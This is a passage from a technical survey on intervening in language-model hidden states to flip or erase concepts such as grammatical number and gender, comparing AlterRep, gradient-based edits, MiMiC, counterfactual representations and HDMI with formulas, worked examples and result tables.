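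They also tested two models that classify whether one sentence follows from another, and no edit shifted more than 1% of the probability. But these models output "yes" for every test item, with or without an edit, so the test was unlikely to detect any use of syntax.

In a final experiment, they edited hidden states towards the correct parse to help the question-answering model with hard questions, such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" This typically improved its answers. But with the highest dropout rates, performance got worse again when the search pushed the loss very low. They suspect that these edits produced hidden states unlike any the model normally computes.

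### Limiting the search with FGSM and PGD

The 2021 search doesn't limit how far the hidden state can move. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) warn in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* that this risks indiscriminate damage. They instead use two standard adversarial attack methods, both of which limit the change in each number in the hidden state to a fixed amount *ε*.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it to push an image away from its correct label. The version that pushes towards a chosen label, described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), has a minus sign. For a hidden state *h*, a probe *g* and a target value *y′*, it is

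$$h' = h - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_h L(g(h), y')\big).$$

The update uses only the sign of the gradient, so every number in *h* with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly *ε*. For example, with *h* = (0.5, 2), a gradient of (0.3, −0.01) and *ε* = 0.1, the result is (0.4, 2.1). The second number moves as far as the first, although it hardly affects the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size *α* and recomputes the gradient each time:

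$$h^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(h^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_h L(g(h^{t}), y')\big)\Big).$$

If a number has moved more than *ε* from its starting value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. Recomputing the gradient at each step lets PGD follow a curved boundary that a single step might miss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents evidence that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients.

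Davies and colleagues applied both recipes to the final layer of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model, and chose *ε* = 0.1. Even random changes did considerable damage at 0.3, and edits below 0.1 changed only a few predictions.

Davies and colleagues tested 14 relations between words, such as "is a" and "part of". A model scores 1 if attacking the relevant relation replaces all its top predictions and attacking the other 13 replaces none. BERT averaged 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334. A model would score 13/14, or about 0.93, if the attacks changed nothing, so the attacks on irrelevant relations must have replaced at least about 60% of BERT's top predictions. Davies and colleagues take this as a sign that the models partly rely on irrelevant associations, but unintended damage from the attacks would also lower the score.

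### More expressive and less controlled than a linear flip

AlterRep leaves the part of a hidden state perpendicular to its chosen directions unchanged. Plain gradient descent on a two-way linear probe would do the same, because its gradient always points along the probe's vector *w*. But FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves every number in the hidden state equally far, even those with little weight in *w*. If the entries of *w* follow a bell curve, a little over a third of the squared length of an FGSM step is perpendicular to *w*. Adam has a similar effect because it rescales the step for each number separately. With a nonlinear probe, the direction of the edit differs from one hidden state to the next, so there is no fixed perpendicular part to preserve.

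A gradient search can change information that a linear probe can't read. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT model trained to produce legal moves in the board game Othello. Nonlinear probes could read the board from the model's hidden states, but linear probes did poorly. Editing the hidden states to represent a different board could change the model's moves to match.

A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the board was linearly encoded after all. The model represents each piece as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, while the earlier probes had looked for black and white. With the new labels, vector addition was enough to control the model's moves. A nonlinear edit can therefore work even when the encoding is linear. Canby and colleagues found that in BERT, gradient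 methods were more reliable in the early and middle layers, and AlterRep was more reliable in the last few.

The newest variant, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026), uses no probe. It follows the gradient of the model's own logits, for example the logit of "are" minus that of "is". This avoids any mismatch between what a probe detects and what the model uses. But because the search optimizes directly for a change in the verb, that change is useless as evidence about how the model represents number. In the 2021 experiment, the shift from "was" to "were" was informative because the search had targeted only the parse.

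Khorasani and colleagues note in a footnote that edits like these answer interventional questions, not counterfactual ones in Pearl's sense. This also applies to what Tucker, Qian and Levy call "counterfactual embeddings".

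## Mapping the representations of male biographies onto those of female ones

MiMiC ("minimally modified counterfactuals") gets its edit from the statistics of two whole classes, such as biographies of men and women, rather than from a probe, as AlterRep and the gradient searches do. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) designed it to move the hidden states of one class as little as possible while making their average and spread match those of the other class.

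### The map

Let *μ* and Σ be the mean and covariance matrix of the class to be moved, and *μ*′ and Σ′ those of the target class. A covariance matrix records how much each number in the hidden state varies and how the numbers vary together. MiMiC leaves the target class alone and changes each hidden state *h* in the other class to

$$s(h) = \mu' + A(h-\mu), \qquad A = \Sigma^{-1/2}\left(\Sigma^{1/2}\,\Sigma'\,\Sigma^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\Sigma^{-1/2}.$$

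The formula subtracts the old mean, stretches what remains, and adds the new mean. An exponent of 1/2 stands for a matrix square root. Multiplying out *A*Σ*A* gives Σ′, so the moved states have the target's covariance.

Many other matrices would also produce the right covariance. MiMiC's is the one that moves the states least. The average squared distance moved is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert s(h)-h\rVert^2 = \lVert \mu'-\mu\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma' - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(A\Sigma),$$

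where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on the choice of *A*. The best choice therefore keeps the new numbers as closely tied to the old ones as possible.

If the representation is a single number instead of a vector, *A* is the ratio of the target class's standard deviation to the source class's. If the source class has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the target class has mean −1 and standard deviation 2, MiMiC sends *x* to −1 + 2(*x* − 2). The point 3 is one standard deviation above the source mean, so it goes to 1, which is one standard deviation above the target mean. The table compares this map with three others.

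| Map | Formula | 3 becomes | New standard deviation | Mean squared distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of means | *x* − 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| MiMiC | 2*x* − 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| MiMiC with the slope reversed | 3 − 2*x* | −3 | 2 | 18 |
| LEACE-Switch | 1 − *x* | −2 | 1 | 13 |

All four maps move the class mean to −1, but they don't all send the point 3 to the same place. The third also shows that matching the mean and covariance doesn't determine the map. Singh and colleagues write in an appendix that these two constraints fully specify it, but slopes of 2 and −2 both satisfy them. The requirement of least movement rules out −2.

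LEACE-Switch comes from *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026). It uses the LEACE formula but subtracts the concept component twice instead of once, which reverses the sign of the covariance between the hidden states and the concept. The row in the table assumes the two classes are equally common. LEACE-Switch swaps the two classes, so when Gaintseva and colleagues used it to turn horses into motorcycles in an image generator, it also turned motorcycles into horses. They built a one-way version, MidSteer, to avoid this.

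Singh and colleagues prove that the plain shift is the smallest affine edit of one class that makes the two class means equal. Equal means prevent every linear probe from distinguishing the classes, as Belrose and colleagues showed for LEACE. By the same argument, MiMiC also prevents this for probes that use squares and pairwise products of the numbers in a hidden state.

### Optimal transport and its limits

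An optimal transport map moves one distribution onto another with, here, the smallest average squared distance. If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), MiMiC is this map, because a Gaussian's mean and covariance determine it completely. If the two covariances are also equal, *A* is the identity matrix and MiMiC reduces to the shift of means, as *One Vector or Many?* (2026) notes. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) adds that the shift is not optimal when the covariances differ significantly.

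Real classes needn't be Gaussian, and MiMiC matches only their mean and covariance, not other features such as skew or clusters. Suppose half of the target class in the example is tightly clustered around −3 and half around 1. Its mean is still −1 and its standard deviation still 2, so MiMiC moves the source points exactly as before. If the source class is Gaussian, about 38% of its points land between −2 and 0, where the target class has none. A probe with curved boundaries could easily tell the moved points from the real ones. CHaRS, a later method that *One Vector or Many?* examines, divides each class into clusters and finds a transport plan between the clusters.

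Even a perfect match between the classes would not make the map a counterfactual in Pearl's sense. De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, point out that infinitely many maps carry one continuous distribution exactly onto another. Choosing one of them as the counterfactual requires causal assumptions that no experiment can test. Under a linear model with additive noise, for example, the counterfactual is a pure shift. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) likewise finds that optimal transport recovers the counterfactuals of a causal model only in specific cases. When a concept has three or more values, mapping from the first to the second and then to the third may also give a different result from mapping straight to the third. *Transport for Conditional Sampling* (2026) concludes that optimal transport maps are invalid as counterfactual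 models for such concepts when the data have several dimensions.

### Predicting professions and reducing toxic text

Singh and colleagues first tested MiMiC on BiasInBios, a collection of short web biographies labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They took hidden states from the last layer of three models and mapped the male ones onto the female ones. To choose which states to move, they used a small neural network that recognised gender with 96.8% accuracy. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the profession.

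They measured bias by comparing how often the classifier correctly identifies the profession of men and of women who share it. The table gives the root mean square of this gap over professions, followed by the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Edit | BERT-base | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 / 79.9 | 0.168 / 67.6 | 0.143 / 78.6 |
| LEACE | 0.137 / 79.7 | 0.093 / 67.0 | 0.133 / 79.5 |
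| Shift of means | 0.141 / 79.7 | 0.094 / 67.0 | 0.139 / 79.7 |
| MiMiC | 0.093 / 78.5 | 0.070 / 66.0 | 0.085 / 78.3 |

MiMiC reduced the gap the most in every model and lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points. In BERT and Llama, shifting only the means reduced the gap less than a quarter as much, so matching the covariances mattered. Male and female biographies also stopped forming separate groups. After MiMiC, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours had the same gender label, roughly as expected by chance.

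These results show that MiMiC makes the representations of male and female biographies look more alike to a profession classifier. The dataset has no pairs of biographies that differ only in gender, so the results don't show whether MiMiC moved the representation of each man's biography to where that of the same biography about a woman would have been.

In the other main experiment, Singh and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 Large write less toxic text. They fitted the map on comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. While the model was writing, they applied the map at each step where the last hidden state was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. They tested this on 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 short continuations for each. An automatic rater scored every continuation, and they averaged each prompt's worst score across all prompts.

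This average fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with the shift of means and to 0.29 with MiMiC. The best competing method, DExperts, reached 0.21 but needs additional trained models. The text also became less fluent. Its perplexity under a larger model rose from 24.7 to 30.7 with MiMiC and to 27.2 with DExperts.

Applying MiMiC at every step, whether or not the state looked toxic, cut the toxicity score to 0.17 but raised GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 22.6 to 54.0. MiMiC's formula is meant only for states from the source class, and it moves states that already belong to the target class. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues later looked for side effects of MiMiC in individual generated sentences.

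### Replacing only the concept component

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, change a smaller part of the hidden state. They want to know how much a classifier's prediction depends on a concept, for instance whether it would label a text differently if the person in it had another gender. Their method has three steps:

1. Find the directions in which the hidden states covary with the concept. For a two-valued concept there is only one, along the line between the two class means.
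2. Split the hidden state into the part along these directions and the perpendicular remainder, and keep the remainder.
3. Using only texts that have the target value, fit a linear regression that predicts the concept part from the remainder. Replace the original concept part with this prediction.

Suppose a hidden state is (3, 2) and the concept lies along the first axis. If the regression on female texts predicts a first number of −1 − 0.5 × (second number), the altered state is (−2, 2). This result doesn't depend on the original 3, so two texts that differ only along the concept axis get the same altered state, even if one was much more strongly gendered. MiMiC would keep some of that difference.

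Lemberger and Saillenfest justify this with a structural causal model. In it, the concept part depends on the remainder, the concept's value and random noise, which is independent for each value. Observing a man's biography reveals the noise for "male" but nothing about the noise for "female". The counterfactual is therefore a range of possible states, and the regression gives their average. If both values shared the same noise, the counterfactual would be a single state that depended on the original concept part. They reject this option because they see nothing in how people write texts that would justify such a fixed geometric relationship, but their own assumption of independent noise is no easier to test.

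To estimate the concept's effect on one text, they run the classifier on the original and the altered hidden state. The effect is half the sum of the absolute changes in the classifier's probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 1. They then average it over many texts.

### Checking the estimates against real edits

Lemberger and Saillenfest built EEEC+, a dataset for which they could compute the right answer. It contains 40,000 short texts made from templates, each about a person in one of five moods. A program produced true counterfactuals by swapping names and pronouns, for example replacing "Heidi" and "her" with "Hugh" and "him". A classifier then predicted the mood from BERT's hidden states.

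They trained the classifier on balanced and skewed data. In the balanced data, mood had no relation to gender or race. In the data skewed by gender, 80% of the joyful texts but only 20% of the others were about women. The data skewed by race had the same proportions for African Americans. All tests used balanced data.

| Concept and training data | Same mood predicted for altered state and true counterfactual | True average effect | Estimated average effect |
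|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 82.7% | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender, skewed | 71.8% | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race, balanced | 82.9% | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race, skewed | 73.9% | 0.192 | 0.211 |

The estimates are close to the truth in the skewed data, where the classifier had learned to associate mood with gender or race. In the balanced data, they are about a tenth of the true effect, probably because replacing one name with another changes more than gender, and the measure adds up changes in either direction instead of letting them cancel. The low estimate may therefore describe the classifier's gender bias reasonably well, but it poorly predicts what happens when someone rewrites a particular text.

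Lemberger and Saillenfest also compared estimated and true effects for individual texts in the skewed data. For gender, the correlation was above 0.75 in a subset containing 66% of the texts. However, they chose the texts for which the altered state and the true counterfactual gave the most similar predictions. This selection favours a high correlation and requires already knowing the true counterfactuals.

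### When gender and profession are correlated

MiMiC and the method of Lemberger and Saillenfest share a weakness. Both learn the difference between two classes, which includes everything more common in one class than in the other. If more of the men in a dataset are surgeons and more of the women are nurses, the difference between male and female biographies is partly a difference between surgeons and nurses.

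Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, one for gender (1 for male, −1 for female) and one for profession (1 for surgeon, −1 for nurse). Suppose also that 80% of the men and 20% of the women are surgeons. The mean is then (1, 0.6) for men and (−1, −0.6) for women. The two classes have the same covariance, so MiMiC adds (−2, −1.2) to every male state. This moves a male surgeon's state from (1, 1) to (−1, −0.2), whereas a female surgeon's state is (−1, 1). The shift changes the gender but also moves the profession past the midpoint between surgeon and nurse. Lemberger and Saillenfest's method and LEACE-Switch give the same result here.

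This can make a fair classifier look biased. If a classifier uses only the second number and ignores gender, the edit would still change its output from "surgeon" to "nurse", and an auditor might conclude that it discriminates.

Training a new classifier after the edit can hide the edit's effect on profession. In the example, the moved male nurses are at −2.2 on the profession axis and the female nurses at −1, while the surgeons are at −0.2 and 1. A new classifier with its boundary at −0.6 would label everyone correctly. So the small loss of accuracy in Singh and colleagues' biography experiment, where they trained the classifier after the edit, doesn't show that MiMiC left profession unchanged.

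If the correlation is strong enough, accuracy falls even after retraining. Singh and colleagues mapped Llama 2 7B's hidden states for tweets in standard American English onto those for tweets in African-American English. They varied the share of African-American English tweets with positive sentiment, keeping both dialects and both sentiments equally common overall. When the share was 50%, MiMiC barely changed a sentiment classifier's accuracy (84.5% before and 83.8% after). When it was 95%, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 64.7%, and the shift of means lowered it just as much. The paper's main text gives somewhat different percentages but also reports a large drop.

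Any method that makes the two groups identical unavoidably loses some accuracy. In the 95% case, only 5% of the standard English tweets are positive. If the groups are identical, a classifier labels the same share of each as positive. Whatever that share is, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least 95 − 5 = 90 percentage points, so its accuracy can't exceed 55%. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a general bound of this kind. The classifier in the experiment did better than 55%, so the edited groups still differed in some way.

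Lemberger and Saillenfest's results fit the same pattern. Their altered states agreed with the true counterfactuals about 10 percentage points less often in the skewed data. They attribute this to the correlation between the concept and the predicted label. However, the classifier also relied more on gender or race in the skewed data, which would magnify any error in the edit.

They also tried their method on restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the service. Changing the service from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.36 stars with the human edits but by 2.02 stars with the altered hidden states. Restaurants with good service may also tend to have good food, in which case altering the hidden states would have improved both. A simpler method, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects, came closer to the human edits,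 at 1.46 stars. For individual reviews, the altered states were better at predicting the size of an effect and slightly worse at predicting its direction.

On BiasInBios, Lemberger and Saillenfest used the method to look for professions that a classifier confuses because of gender. Of the men whom the classifier correctly labelled as interior designers after the flip, it had labelled 38% as architects before. Such a result could arise without any bias, as the worked example shows. But the method also recovered eight of the ten pairs of professions that Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues had identified in 2019 by swapping only the gendered words in the biographies, so at least part of the pattern is probably real. Decoded text gives more direct evidence that these edits change more than gender. When Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, used MiMiC to make female biographies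 male and turned the results back into text, the word "developer" became more common.

Profession has to stay the same when we ask how a surgeon's biography would read if the surgeon were a woman, but it may change when we ask how a man's life would have gone had he been born a girl. The class means and covariances are the same for both questions, so we can't use them to decide which changes to allow. De Lara and Ganassali give an example with a known causal structure, in which a gene influences both smoking and health, and smoking also influences health. Had a smoker not smoked, their health would have been different but their gene would have been the same. A map from the smokers in a dataset onto the non-smokers would change the gene too.

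For the question about the surgeon, one remedy is to fit a separate map for each profession, so that male surgeons move onto female surgeons. In the worked example, this would correctly send the male surgeon to (−1, 1). But it requires enough biographies of men and women in every profession, and it prevents changes only to properties that someone has labelled.

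## Whether flipping a concept works better than erasing it

An edit to a hidden state can fail by changing the target concept only partly or by changing other concepts as well. For example, a map from male to female biographies might also move representations of surgeons towards those of nurses. Canby and colleagues measured both kinds of failure for two methods that erase a concept and four that flip it.

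The concept is whether the subject is singular or plural in sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The edit should not change a second concept, whether the noun just before the blank ("keys") is singular or plural. The sentences come from Wikipedia, and the models are BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia. Each edit changes only the hidden state from which the model predicts the verb.

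### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

All three scores use probes that output a probability for each value of a concept. The distance *δ* between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences, so it runs from 0 to 1.

**Completeness** measures how close the edited state comes to the intended result. A perfect flip would make the probe give the new value a probability of 1. If *P̂* is the probe's output after the edit and *P*\* is that ideal, then

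$$c_{\text{flip}} = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^{*}),$$

which is simply the probability of the new value. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.02 before the edit and 0.8 after it, completeness is 0.8.

A perfect erasure should instead leave the probe undecided, with equal probabilities *U* for all *k* values of the concept:

$$c_{\text{erase}} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P, U).$$

The fraction rescales the score so that it still runs from 0 to 1. For a two-valued concept, a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 1, a probability of 0.3 gives 0.6, and a probability of 0 or 1 gives 0.

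**Selectivity** compares a probe's output for the other concept before the edit (*P*) and after it (*P̂*):

$$s = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P, P)}{m},$$

where *m* is the largest distance that any edit could produce. Suppose the probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.63. The distance is 0.27 and the most it could have been is 0.9, so selectivity is 0.7.

**Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two, after averaging each over the test sentences:

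$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either score is low. With a completeness of 0.8 and a selectivity of 0.7, reliability is about 0.75. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity. If its completeness is 0.02, its reliability is only 0.04, while the ordinary average of the two scores would be 0.51.

### Why the scores need separate probes

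The probe that guided an edit can't be a fair test of whether the edit worked. AlterRep's formula guarantees that its own probes predict the intended value, and a gradient search continues until its probe does. Canby and colleagues therefore trained separate "validation probes" on 40% of the sentences. They used another 40% for the probes that guide the edits and the rest for testing.

Canby and colleagues also removed a correlation from the validation probes' training data. In the test sentences that have a second noun, that noun is singular after about 86% of singular subjects but only about 71% of plural ones. A probe trained on such data could partly use one noun to predict whether the other is singular or plural, and its output would then indicate side effects that hadn't happened or miss some that had. To prevent this, they discarded sentences until the grammatical numbers of the two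 nouns were independent. They left the correlation in the guiding probes' training data, since researchers who apply these methods usually can't remove it.

In the final layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 97.3% accuracy and the second noun's with 94.4%.

### INLP against AlterRep

The table gives each method's highest reliability in the final layer across settings. RLACE is an eraser that trains a projection and a linear probe against each other to find a small subspace to remove. AutoAttack combines several adversarial attacks. Canby and colleagues ran only three methods on the larger Pythia models to save computing time.

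| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (erases, linear) | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE (erases, linear) | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep (flips, linear) | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM (flips, nonlinear) | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD (flips, nonlinear) | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
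| AutoAttack (flips, nonlinear) | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

A flipping method performs best in every model. But all the erasers are linear and three of the four flipping methods are not, so the gap between the two groups could come either from flipping rather than erasing or from using nonlinear methods.

INLP and AlterRep are the most closely matched methods, so comparing them comes close to testing whether it is better to discard a concept component or reverse it. AlterRep removes the same kind of component as INLP, then adds it back with the desired sign, multiplied by *α*. With *α* = 0, it would be INLP. The match isn't exact, because Canby and colleagues tuned the number of directions for INLP and *α* for AlterRep. The best version of each may therefore use a different number of directions.

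Whether flipping works better depends on the model. AlterRep scores more than 0.3 higher than INLP in BERT and GPT-2. INLP scores higher in all three Pythia models, by only 0.02 in the smallest but by more than 0.2 in the other two. AlterRep averages 0.62 over the five models, and INLP averages 0.58. These results give little support to the idea that flipping is more reliable in general, and Canby and colleagues don't list it among their three main findings.

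Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also found that INLP erases less precisely than LEACE. LEACE and its flipping counterpart, LEACE-Switch, would be a better matched pair to compare.

Each method has a setting that controls its strength: the number of directions for INLP and RLACE, *α* for AlterRep, and the limit *ε* for the gradient methods. Increasing it generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity. The gradient methods gained a lot of completeness while losing only a little selectivity. INLP and RLACE tended to do little damage to the second noun but left the subject's number partly in place, at least as measured by completeness.

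### Does the scoring favour flipping?

Erasing and flipping have different targets, so the same edited state gets a different completeness score depending on what the edit was for.

| Probability of the new value after the edit | Score as a flip | Score as an erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

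The scoring formulas don't give flipping an automatic advantage, because the erasure score is higher up to a probability of two-thirds. But a flip can succeed anywhere well beyond the boundary, while an erasure has to land almost exactly on it. Overshooting therefore doesn't lower the flip score, but it can reduce the erasure score to zero.

Suppose singular subjects lie around 4 along the concept direction and plural ones around 6, with the validation probe's boundary at 5. INLP moves every state to 0, which removes the distinction between singular and plural. But the probe classifies 0 as firmly singular, so completeness is close to zero. LEACE would move every state to the overall average, which is 4.6 if 70% of the subjects are singular and so also on the singular side. AlterRep with *α* = 4 would move a singular state from 4 to 16 and a plural one from 6 to −24, and both would count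 as nearly perfect flips.

So an eraser can remove all the information about a concept and still get a low score. Canby and colleagues defend this choice of target. When researchers erase a concept to protect privacy, someone may later train a new probe on the erased states. The best that probe could do is predict how common each value is, so that would be the right target for privacy. But a language model with fixed weights cannot adapt to the erased states. If its later layers treat an erased state as singular, the edit has in effect set the concept to singular rather than removed it.

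This is a good reason to want an undecided probe, but that goal makes the numbers hard to compare. About 70% of the test sentences have a singular subject. If an eraser left the probe predicting exactly this proportion, its completeness would be only 0.60, and its reliability could not exceed 0.75. INLP did better than that in Pythia-1.4B, so flipping doesn't win automatically under this scoring. A high score is still harder to reach by erasing than by flipping, which may account for part of AlterRep's lead in BERT and GPT-2.

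### Linear and nonlinear edits by layer

The gap between AlterRep and the gradient methods is easier to interpret because both flip the concept and have the same target. The gradient methods were more reliable than every linear method in every layer of all five models except layers 10 to 12 of BERT, where AlterRep was the most reliable, with high selectivity and nearly perfect completeness.

The ranking of methods hardly changed when Canby and colleagues repeated the test on BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes, though AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layers shrank. The repeat checked whether the original validation probes might have caused this pattern. The most accurate of those were small neural networks, the same type of probe that guides the gradient methods, so they could have been more sensitive to nonlinear edits.

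They suggest that models may encode grammatical number less linearly in their middle layers. The final layer has to make it linearly readable, because the logits are a linear function of the last hidden state. This fits the results for Pythia-160M, where the linear methods worked better in the first and last layers than in between. In GPT-2, however, INLP and AlterRep got much worse in the final layer, where they should do well if this explanation is right. The methods also differ in more than linearity, since only the gradient methods compute a new direction for each hidden state.

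### How reliability relates to the verb

Canby and colleagues also put the edited final-layer states back into the model and measured how often it still gave the correct verb a higher probability than the incorrect one. BERT's accuracy was 98.6% before any edit. For most methods, settings with higher reliability also changed the model's verb more often. AlterRep and the gradient methods could reduce accuracy almost to zero.

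The effect on verbs followed completeness more closely than reliability. The gradient methods changed the most verbs when *ε* was larger than its most reliable value. At that larger value, completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much lower. Choosing the setting with the largest effect on behaviour would therefore cause avoidable side effects. Canby and colleagues instead recommend choosing it by reliability and then looking at the behaviour.

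The larger effect of flipping is partly built into the measure. A perfect flip would make the model choose the wrong verb every time, so accuracy can fall by 98.6 points. After a perfect erasure, the model would have to guess. If it guessed evenly, it would still be right half the time, and accuracy would fall by about 49 points. If it always chose the singular, accuracy would fall by only about 29 points. Within one method, the link between how complete the intervention is and which verbs the model chooses is useful evidence that the validation probes detect something the model uses, but it doesn't show that flipping reveals more than erasing does.

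### HDMI: following the verb instead of a probe

Khorasani and colleagues adopted the same three scores to evaluate HDMI (Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention), the method that uses the model's own logits in place of a guiding probe. It increases the margin between the verb it should produce and the one the model prefers:

$$L = \text{logit}(\text{are}) - \text{logit}(\text{is}).$$

At each step, HDMI computes the gradient of *L* with respect to the hidden state and moves the state slightly along it. In the last layer, this gradient is *e*(are) − *e*(is), the difference between the two verbs' rows in the matrix *E* that turns hidden states into logits.

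Suppose that the row for "are" is (1, 2), the row for "is" is (−1, 2), and the hidden state is (−1, 3). The margin is −2, so "is" is about seven times as likely as "are". The difference between the rows is (2, 0). Adding it once gives (1, 3) and a margin of 2, which reverses the odds and leaves the second number unchanged. Raising only the logit of "are" would instead add (1, 2) and give (0, 5), which ties the verbs and changes the second number unnecessarily. In other cases, raising only the target's logit can favor the other verb by raising its logit more. On the Wikipedia sentences with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, dropping "is" from the objective reduced completeness from 0.94 to 0.74 and left selectivity unchanged at 0.81.

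Khorasani and colleagues edit the last layer by default and take 30 steps of size 1. Since the gradient there doesn't depend on the hidden state, the steps add 30 times the difference between the two rows. All sentences with the same pair of verbs get the same shift, so in this setting HDMI is a linear edit even though it uses gradients.

The table gives completeness, selectivity and reliability on the Wikipedia sentences.

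| Method | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.93 / 0.85 / 0.89 |
| AlterRep | 0.95 / 0.65 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.32 / 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 / 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 1.00 / 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 / 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.71 / 0.53 / 0.61 |

HDMI flips the subject's number about as thoroughly as AlterRep and does less damage to the second noun. Its lead over the gradient methods is harder to trust. FGSM scored at least 0.92 in every GPT-2 and Pythia model that Canby and colleagues tried, but only 0.42 and 0.61 in Khorasani and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different models, but they also tuned the methods differently. Canby and colleagues searched 29 values of *ε* from 0.005 to 5, most of them no larger than 0.2, whereas Khorasani and colleagues list only 0.5, 1 and 10. For AlterRep they list *α* = 0.1 and 0.5, which shrink the reversed component instead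 of enlarging it. Some of the guiding probes for Pythia-70M were also only about 70% accurate until the researchers gave them more training data. HDMI avoids that problem because it has no guiding probe.

They also tested 12 sets of sentence pairs from CausalGym, a benchmark in which each set covers one grammatical phenomenon. At least one other method beat HDMI on five of the sets in Llama and on one in Pythia-70M. HDMI's lowest score in Llama was 0.63, on a set about questions and similar constructions where FGSM scored 0.96.

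Selectivity is less informative on this benchmark. The concept that should stay the same is the most recent preposition, if any, in the last 12 tokens. On several sets, all four methods had a selectivity of exactly 1 in both models, probably because the sentences in these sets hardly differ in their prepositions. A probe would then give the same answer after almost any edit.

A variant of HDMI adjusts earlier hidden states while the model generates text, to suit a word that a user wants later. Asked to change "was" to "were" in "Today, he was upset and left the room", it produced "Today, we were upset and left the room". This could fail when the word to adapt was further away. After a change from "his" to "her", the next sentence began with "She", but the earlier subject was still "the boy". Khorasani and colleagues give examples for this variant but no scores.

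### What validation probes can miss

The validation probes were trained on natural hidden states, so they have to extrapolate to edited ones. Training them on different data from the guiding probe doesn't fully solve this, because an edit that exploits a quirk of the guiding probe may cause the same error in the validation probe. If a hidden state contains the same information more than once, both probes may also read one copy while the model uses another. Canby and colleagues found an effect on verbs that makes this unlikely for the final layer, but they didn't test for that effect in earlier layers.

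In the final layer, a probe may also be unable to distinguish the subject's grammatical number from that of the verb the model is about to produce, because the two agree in nearly every training sentence. HDMI's completeness of 0.94 could therefore mean that it made the model represent several boys instead of one, or only that it made a plural verb more likely, which is what HDMI optimises for.

Selectivity covers only the concepts for which someone has trained a probe. Canby and colleagues used one such concept, and about 83% of their sentences have no second noun to test it on. Hao and Linzen's flips of random directions showed that damage elsewhere can be severe. An edit that also changed the sentence's tense, or what the boy did to the door, would get the same selectivity score as one that didn't.

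## Turning altered biography embeddings back into text

If researchers turn an altered hidden state back into text, a reader can notice side effects that nobody trained a probe to detect. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, the published version of *Intervention Lens*, did this with short biographies from BiasInBios. Their method has three steps:

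1. **Encode.** GTR-base, a model built for text search, computes a last-layer hidden state for every token of a biography *s*. Averaging these gives a single vector of 768 numbers for the whole text, *h* = enc(*s*), called its embedding.
2. **Intervene.** A function *f* changes or erases the gender in the embedding, giving *h′* = *f*(*h*).
3. **Invert.** An inversion model writes a text whose own embedding should be close to *h′*.

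The result is the string counterfactual

$$s' = \mathrm{enc}^{-1}\big(f(\mathrm{enc}(s))\big).$$

The inverse enc⁻¹ is only approximate, so *s′* can differ from *s* even if *f* changes nothing.

### Recovering a text from its embedding

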